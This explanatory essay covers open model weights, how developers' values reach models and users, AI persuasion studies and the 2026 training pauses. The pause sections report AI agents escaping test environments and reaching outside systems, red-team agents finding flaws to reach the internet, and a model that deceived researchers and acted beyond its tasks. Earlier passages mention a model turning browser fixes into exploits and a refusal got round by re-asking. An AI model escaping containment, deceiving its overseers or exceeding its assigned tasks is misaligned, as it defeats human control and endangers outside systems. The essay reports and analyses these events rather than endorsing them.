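On 70 short tasks set by AISI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran longer tests that simulate an attack on a whole network, including one with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, and a run cost about $46, compared with $85 for the closed model. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so these results don't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

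These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI warns that the narrower gap it found doesn't predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Some developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

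A lab that withholds its best model therefore keeps that level of capability from the public for roughly four to seven months. The delay would be longer if the labs that now publish their weights also withheld them, or if those labs could no longer learn from closed models. One inexpensive way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this.

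### Zuckerberg's argument about centralisation

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Zuckerberg argues for spreading AI widely because he thinks the greatest danger is that one company, government or AI system will become too powerful for anyone to check. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they would use it to secure their own systems. Axios' *Zuckerberg* quotes him as being "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

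He expects defenders to stay ahead because they will usually have more computing power and so get more out of the same models. There is some evidence for this. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that critics replied that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a criminal gang can.

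Zuckerberg's comparison with lawyers leaves out this difference in speed. In court, both sides get a turn and a judge decides, but a hacker chooses when to attack. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 per browser release. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before users receive the update, and the model used that code to work out how to exploit the flaw. Users who hadn't yet received the update would have been vulnerable even if everyone had had the same model.

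The difference could be greater in biology. Zuckerberg admits there is little precedent, and would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge. When Zuckerberg made a similar case for openness in 2024, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI told TIME that a virus can spread and kill within days, while deploying a treatment can take years.

Bostrom had also questioned whether many AI systems would keep one another in check. Copies of the same model may all have the same flaw, and openness makes copying more likely. Zuckerberg's suggestion that several labs build models with different values would help, but it requires several independent labs at the frontier, and publishing one lab's weights doesn't create them.

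Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for people who expect a single lab to gain lasting control over everyone else. They have a strong reason to want weights widely available, even if some crime results. The reason to keep weights private is equally strong for people who think a small group could use them to kill millions. The two sides disagree about which disaster is more likely, and the record of open models can't resolve this because none so far has been capable of causing either.

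Zuckerberg's policy also falls short of his argument. He described labs that train powerful models and keep them for themselves as the most dangerous scenario, but two months later Meta was withholding the weights of Muse Wonder. He hasn't strictly contradicted himself, since selling access to a closed model is different from hiding it, but customers can use such a model only on Meta's terms. He has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them, but as controlling shareholder he can replace the directors.

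### Conviction or commercial interest

Publishing Llama also suited Meta's business. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that giving a model away did not undercut Meta's revenue, as it would for a company that sells access to its models. He also resented Apple's control over what Meta could offer on iPhones, and didn't want to depend on another company's AI. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, told Goldman that free models would prevent one or two firms from controlling all access to AI. Bostrom had described this kind of motive in general terms, writing that a firm may give away an invention if that makes something else it owns more valuable.

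Commercial interest seems to explain much of the timing of decisions to release or withhold model weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 when it was well behind its rivals, withheld those of Muse Spark when it had nearly caught up, and released a version of Muse Spark when it had something better to sell. Conviction alone would not explain why Meta's policy changed with its competitive position. OpenAI and Alibaba also released the weights of models weaker than the ones they sold.

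Zuckerberg's advisers had also changed by 2026, however. LeCun and Pineau, who had argued for releasing Llama 2's weights, both left in 2025, and Wang joined from outside the company. With different advisers, Zuckerberg might have released Muse Spark's weights in April. Models had also become more dangerous, so a person with the same convictions could reasonably have become more cautious. Meta's history alone isn't enough to separate these explanations.

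Comparing companies doesn't settle it either. Anthropic was also behind OpenAI in 2023 and did not publish its weights, which fits its leaders' worries about misuse. But Anthropic makes its money by selling access to its models, so a founder with no such worries might have done the same. The 2023 split inside Meta is better evidence because both sides worked for the same business. The economist Abhishek Nagaraj told Goldman that Meta's choice was "hard to justify" in purely economic terms, which suggests that Zuckerberg's own views could have influenced it.

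### What would have differed without Llama

Other developers were already publishing models when Zuckerberg made his decision. A research institute in Abu Dhabi had published Falcon, with 40 billion parameters, in May 2023. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion and performed better. At the end of November, Alibaba and DeepSeek each published a model of similar size that they said outperformed it, and the French company Mistral published another in December. If all three companies would have published these models without Llama 2, its release brought that level of open access forward by four or five months.

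Mistral and DeepSeek might have taken longer without Meta. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on the first LLaMA, and DeepSeek's first large language model closely followed LLaMA's published design. The difference was perhaps closer to a year. Part of it may have come from Meta's decision to publish the first LLaMA's design in a research paper, which was much less controversial than Llama 2.

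If Meta had withheld Llama's weights, that would probably have changed which country the leading open models came from more than when they appeared. In late 2024 Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that more than 90% of the open models in use were based on Llama. Without it, most developers would probably have been using French, Emirati or Chinese models by then. But the American lead that Llama created was gone by 2026, so Meta seems only to have delayed China's lead in open models by a year or two. How quickly Chinese labs could catch up also depended on American export controls on chips, which Meta didn't set.

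Llama's most lasting effect may be on developers' tools. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a free program for running the first LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It now runs many other companies' models, and Mint lists it among the programs that can run Muse Spark Open. Without LLaMA, somebody would surely have written a similar program for another model, but perhaps later and for a different design.

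Llama probably had little effect on the best closed models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were going to train anyway. By 2026 it probably also had little effect on which open models were available, since several Chinese labs had the money, the skill and their own reasons to release model weights.

Any lab that has a capability can make it public by publishing its model weights, so the capability stays private only if every such lab withholds them. The labs with the most influence over access are therefore those whose best models no other lab can match. If one of them published its weights, everyone would get that model's capabilities about four months earlier in general, or six to seven months earlier for hacking. A lab in the middle of the field has much less influence, whether it publishes or not. A government could bind every lab in its country at once, but Mozilla reports that the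 US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

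## What developers believe, and whether it reaches their models and users

Developers influence a model's answers before its release. Their outlook could reach the public this way if their views differ from other people's, those views enter the models, and the models change what users think. If any of these conditions is false, putting people with a different outlook in charge of a lab would do little to change public opinion, although it could still affect the lab's other decisions.

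### Developers and the public

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years. About three-quarters of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public.

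The two groups agreed much more about regulation. About 60% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Replacing typical experts with randomly chosen members of the public would therefore do little to increase labs' support for stricter rules.

The experts also disagreed with one another. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Working for a company may make people trust companies more, or people who already trust companies may be more likely to work for them.

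These experts are a much wider group than the people who run frontier labs, and the results represent only those who chose to answer. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), another survey of AI researchers and the public, recommends that future research focus on the people who develop frontier systems.

Surveys of researchers' values have the same limitation. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues, including Allan Dafoe, surveyed 524 machine learning researchers, who had little trust in national militaries to develop AI in the public interest. Americans in general, surveyed a year earlier, trusted the US military about as much as they trusted university researchers. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

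Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public about training models on copyrighted work without the owners' consent. Among the academics and professionals, 31% accepted this, compared with 4% of the public. The sample was small, mostly European and made up of volunteers, but 64% of the academics and professionals opposed the practice, and many labs did it anyway. Either the people in charge of those labs have unusual views, or competition matters more to them than what most people in their field think is right.

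The leaders of AI labs don't share one outlook. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be only one or two years away. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares such a system to a country of 50 million geniuses and thinks a government adviser might well call it the most serious security threat in a century. But he rejects the idea that AI will inevitably try to seize power, and he favours limited regulation for now. Yann LeCun, while he was at Meta, called the idea that AI threatens humanity preposterous. Mark Zuckerberg worries most about centralisation. Elon Musk founded xAI partly because he thought other labs were training their models to be politically correct.

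Developers' public statements are imperfect evidence of what they believe, since a company that advertises its caution has a commercial reason to talk about danger. Amodei argues that people who don't build AI systems every day are poor judges of how often neat theories about those systems turn out to be wrong. If he is right, some of the difference between developers' views and the public's comes from experience rather than from values or self-interest. But Amodei and LeCun both have plenty of experience, so it can't explain why they disagree.

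### How a lab puts values into a model

A lab first trains a base model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and the model picks up whatever attitudes are common there. The lab then trains it further, in a stage called post-training, to make it a useful assistant.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score, so that if answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the chance that a person prefers A is

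1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The lab then adjusts the main model until it produces answers with higher scores. The result depends on the values of the raters and of the staff who write the raters' instructions.

A lab can also write down its principles and have a model judge answers against them, which reduces the need for human ratings. Anthropic called its principles a constitution and took some of them from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A lab can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation. Staff can change it in minutes without retraining the model, so it is the quickest way for one person's opinion to reach millions of users.

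### Whether models share their makers' politics

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested 19 models from eight countries. A model's answers to direct political questions can change with the wording, so they asked each model simply to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in as many of six languages as it supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how the writer seemed to feel about the person, from very negative to very positive.

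The differences between countries were mostly predictable. American models asked in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models asked in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The language of the question also affected the answers.

The differences among American labs fit their leaders' outlooks less well. Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and strong central authority. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Musk's influence might explain Grok's leaning, but Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei have no obvious political outlook in common that Zuckerberg doesn't share.

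The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. Buyl and colleagues measured what the models wrote and knew where the companies were based, but they didn't measure what anyone at those companies believed, and they say they did not try to identify the causes. The results for one model do suggest that deliberate aims can have an effect. A German group designed Teuken to reflect European values, and its answers in French and Spanish stood out from those of all the other models, leaning towards progressive pluralism.

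To find out when such preferences appear, Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with the post-trained versions from the same labs. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. They then swapped the countries and asked again to cancel out any effect of order.

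The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was about neutral towards China. After post-training, the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training also shifted the other models, usually in the direction expected from where they were made. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable.

Seven labs are too few to be confident about the pattern. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. Qwen was also the only model that ended up clearly on China's side. The models were small, and base models may have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out.

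Even with Qwen, we don't know whether anyone at Alibaba wanted this result. Bladon and Bent point out that training a model to be helpful or to avoid harm could change its view of countries as a side effect. On one version of the question, an instruction to be as neutral as possible reduced the odds in China's favour from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1, but did not remove the preference. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (*Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, 2025) also found that simple instructions did little to stop models from favouring particular countries' accounts of history.

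### What happened when xAI changed Grok's instructions

The events at xAI in 2025 are better evidence of individuals' influence, because Grok's answers changed within days while its customers and the law stayed the same. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and began publishing them.

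In early July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well supported. Two days later Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted that instruction, but later blamed older ones that an update had restored for 16 hours. One of them was not to be afraid to offend people.

That same week, Grok's answer to a user was that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. By the next day, the answer had changed to low fertility, one of Musk's long-standing worries. The New York Times then tested successive versions of Grok on political survey questions. By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

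The fertility answer is a very clear case of a founder's opinion entering a model. It also suggests that such influence can be short-lived, since a developer can rewrite a system prompt in a morning. Musk also couldn't get exactly what he wanted. He complained that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok through the system prompt, but that the underlying model contained too much garbage.

### Training data, customers and governments

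The main alternative explanation, suggested by Musk's complaint, is that models get their politics from the text they are trained on. Chinese state media appear in the text labs use for training, and further training an open model on such material makes its answers about China's leaders more favourable. Comparing base models with post-trained ones, as Bladon and Bent did, helps to separate this influence from later choices. But labs also choose the training text, so a full test would have to vary the text while keeping post-training the same.

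Customers are another possible cause. Buyl and colleagues found that Baidu's model was more favourable to figures associated with central planning, while Alibaba's was more favourable to those associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. They suggest this is because Baidu builds for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one. A study could separate the effect of customers from that of leaders' intentions by comparing a lab's models before and after it changes its chief executive but not its market, or enters a new market under the same chief executive.

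Both Chinese companies also have to obey the same government, which has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023. Under technical guidance issued in 2024, providers should test their models on at least 2,000 questions, and the models should refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions on forbidden subjects. A founder who privately disagreed with the rules would still have to train a compliant model. Comparing Chinese models from before and after the rules would help measure their effect, if researchers also used models from elsewhere to estimate what would have changed anyway.

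The American rule is weaker. An executive order of July 2025 against "woke AI" directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It does not restrict what companies sell to the public, but it could still affect public models because a lab may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. To estimate the effect, one could compare labs that sell to federal agencies with those that don't. If the first group's models moved 5 points to the right after the order and the second group's moved 2, the estimated effect would be 3 points. But most leading American labs want government contracts, so there would be few to compare them with. The order can't have caused what happened to Grok in early July, because Trump signed it about two weeks later.

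None of these comparisons measures intentions directly. In a better experiment, researchers would record the political views of several teams, then give each team the same base model. Each team would write the principles and rate the answers for the same product. If the finished models differed in the same way as the teams' views, those views would probably be the cause, since the data, customers and law would be the same for every team.

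In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the result overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, but the two gave similar answers to political survey questions. People who argue that developers' outlook shapes their models therefore seem to overestimate how much it matters who writes the general principles. Specific instructions, like those xAI gave Grok, may matter more.

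### Whether models change users' minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human assigned to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

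The human persuaders included debating champions who had researched the subjects in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion relative to the comparison group, and how many points further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
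| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI models seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims affected persuasion more than their accuracy did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

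In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

These effects had faded considerably when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The earlier conversations also made no detectable difference to how much participants gave from a new £1. But many people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

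The researchers in these experiments also told the models which side to argue, whereas a lab's political leaning would normally reach users through answers that nobody intended as persuasion. In a 2024 study closer to ordinary use, Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with a model from Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI that had no instructions to persuade them. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But the leaders of those companies disagree about a good deal, so the shift may reflect similar training data rather than any founder's influence.

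Labs don't have a monopoly on persuasive AI either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 people. The researchers took a small open model and used a second model to choose its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly equal to that of a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, a bigger gap than the researchers would expect from a hundred times as much computing power. A political campaign with an open model and skilled staff could therefore build a good persuader without a leading lab's permission.

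A campaign can't easily get the lab's audience. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, and most never see the system prompt. The lab decides which positions its model will argue for and which it will refuse to defend, so it would have influence even if every campaign had equal access to the model.

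## Who set the pace of development from 2023 to 2026

A lab can rewrite a chatbot's instructions in a morning at almost no cost. Slowing work on its next model is much riskier, because customers, researchers and investors may go to a rival. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and both companies later paused anyway. For each decision, we can ask who made it, how long it lasted, and whether rivals or governments forced it.

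### Five days without Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, so investors had no vote. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

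The directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff. The staff's reasons for wanting Altman back included money, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt.

The evidence that Altman's dismissal was a fight between caution and speed is weak, though people often describe it that way. A law firm hired by OpenAI to investigate concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, the board had little control over the pace even before it dismissed him. We can't tell whether another chief executive would have slowed OpenAI down, but a board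 that tried to do so against the wishes of nearly all the company's staff would probably have failed.

In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that researchers hold more power than their chief executives, and gives Sam Altman's return to OpenAI as one example. His reason is that their skills are scarce. An AI expert once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. The best researchers can earn $5 million a year or more, and losing them could be fatal to a lab. They can also start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

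He admits that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the company's leaders control that money. When people resign because they can't change a lab's direction, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

Altman's return shows that researchers can defeat a board, but testing whether they have more power than their chief executive requires cases where the two disagreed. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, gives one from 2018, when Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a military contract. But Reis also notes that AI companies have since done more military work with less resistance from their staff.

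### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It dropped that promise in the third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

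Anthropic made both decisions itself. No law required either one, and its leaders could revoke the promise without asking anyone outside the company. The promise had lasted 29 months, less than one presidential term. The new condition suggests that competition was an important reason for the change. Under that condition, Anthropic no longer had to stop in the kind of close race that Bostrom had worried about.

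Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway, even though, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the American labs were rarely more than a few months apart. The written policy was therefore a poor guide to the company's actions.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents escaped from closed test or training environments and reached outside computer systems without permission. Altman said the first incident, in July, had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and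 had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time stopping most work with its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, some of which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, decided for itself that its systems were safe enough, and resumed training on 1 October. It also barred internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Three weeks after training resumed, the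 outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several more vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's delay was longer. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that he said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend.

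UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

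Outsiders can't easily check how much a developer gives up by such a delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the later stages, as it would have anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was a large sacrifice in itself. The delay came days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, so the company was not short of money and its new shareholders had already paid.

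### The release OpenAI cancelled

A lab can also slow development by withholding a model it has already trained. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release. Citing a Wall Street Journal article, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that in internal tests the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks.

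OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company had planned the earlier release for October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an improved model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the new model came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's strongest one on a test of professional work. OpenAI withheld a model despite this competition, but the competition gave it a strong reason to have another ready soon.

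| Decision | Who made it | How long it lasted | Forced by rivals or governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | OpenAI's board | 5 days | No, but staff and Microsoft forced its reversal |
| End of the promise to pause, February 2026 | Anthropic | The promise had lasted 29 months | Rivals influenced it |
| First training pause, summer 2026 | OpenAI | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | No known order |
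| Second training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | 11 days | No known order |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | 17 to 47 days until a successor | No known order |
| Delayed pretraining, November 2026 | Anthropic | At least 6 weeks | No known order |

Company leaders themselves seem to have decided every slowdown in 2026, and none had lasted more than a few months by early December. This is good evidence that developers can control the pace for weeks, but it doesn't show whether they could do so for a year. Political pressure may also have mattered, even without a government order. For example, a new Congress was due to meet in January, and a company that hoped to influence its AI laws had a reason to look responsible.

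### Asking for a slower race

Many of the people who made these decisions also said they could not slow down much on their own. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

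The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but they didn't ask for a pause. They argued that no company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's summary in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It expected that the world might "at some point" need to slow AI down. Because executives and researchers signed together, we can't tell from the letter which group has more power.

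Axios compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by continuing development regardless of what the others do, although all might prefer that everyone slowed down. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone, which no lab would do in a strict prisoner's dilemma. The comparison probably fits long pauses better than short ones, since a lab with a lead of a few months would still be ahead after a delay of two weeks but not after a delay of a year.

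*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and this had made progress much faster since about the summer. Amodei also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the July incident, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

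Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei, the most prominent developer to argue for a slowdown, left most of his plan to governments. Anthropic could commit only to the first step by itself. Amodei thought that some forms of coordination between companies would raise legal problems without government support, and the third step is a matter for states.

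Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month, AI companies signed the White House Accord, in which they advocated steps similar to the first in Amodei's plan.

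Altman's promise fits Amodei's account of how one company can change the others. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. On this view, Anthropic may have sped up AI development overall, even counting its delays.

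Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither possible nor desirable, but he announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. OpenAI said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

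Slowing down may reduce American labs' lead over Chinese labs less than many people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs 6 to 7 months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods, so following closely saves them about 7 months. If American labs kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or automated research would reduce the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. This reasoning is less reassuring for OpenAI and Anthropic as competitors with each other, since they are much closer together.

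### A rough test on the Capabilities Index

If either politicians or developers had changed the pace of AI substantially, we might hope to see it in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The index puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a number α that describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's expected score on the test is

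1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results together. Older and newer models can be compared because enough other models took some of the same tests as each. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that GPT-5 scores 150.

Three of the record scores are 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. There are about 21 months between each model and the next, so the yearly rates of progress are

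(142.3 − 125.8) × 12/21 = 9.4 points

(167 − 142.3) × 12/21 = 14.1 points.

The labs' turn to reasoning models is a more likely cause of the 50% increase in the pace of progress than the change of US administration. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden six weeks after o1 came out, but Epoch AI dates the acceleration to about April 2024, nine months before Trump took office. Epoch AI estimates a rise of about 15 points a year after April 2024, using data up to the end of 2025, and 14 points a year since September 2024, using data up to September 2026. The rate between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. These figures show no clear change in January 2025, although the months between the acceleration and the inauguration were too few to measure the rate in that period well.

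A large and immediate effect would probably have been visible. If the new administration had raised the rate from 15 to 20 points a year on its first day, the record by September 2026 would have been about 8 points above the old trend, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The pauses were far too short for this test to detect. At 15 points a year, the index rises 0.5 points in 11 days, 0.6 in two weeks and 1.7 in six weeks. Epoch AI's score for o1 differs by 0.4 points between two editions of its data. The index also records only the best model available, so it keeps rising if one lab pauses while another releases something better. GPT-6 Astra came out before OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay, so they could affect only later models.

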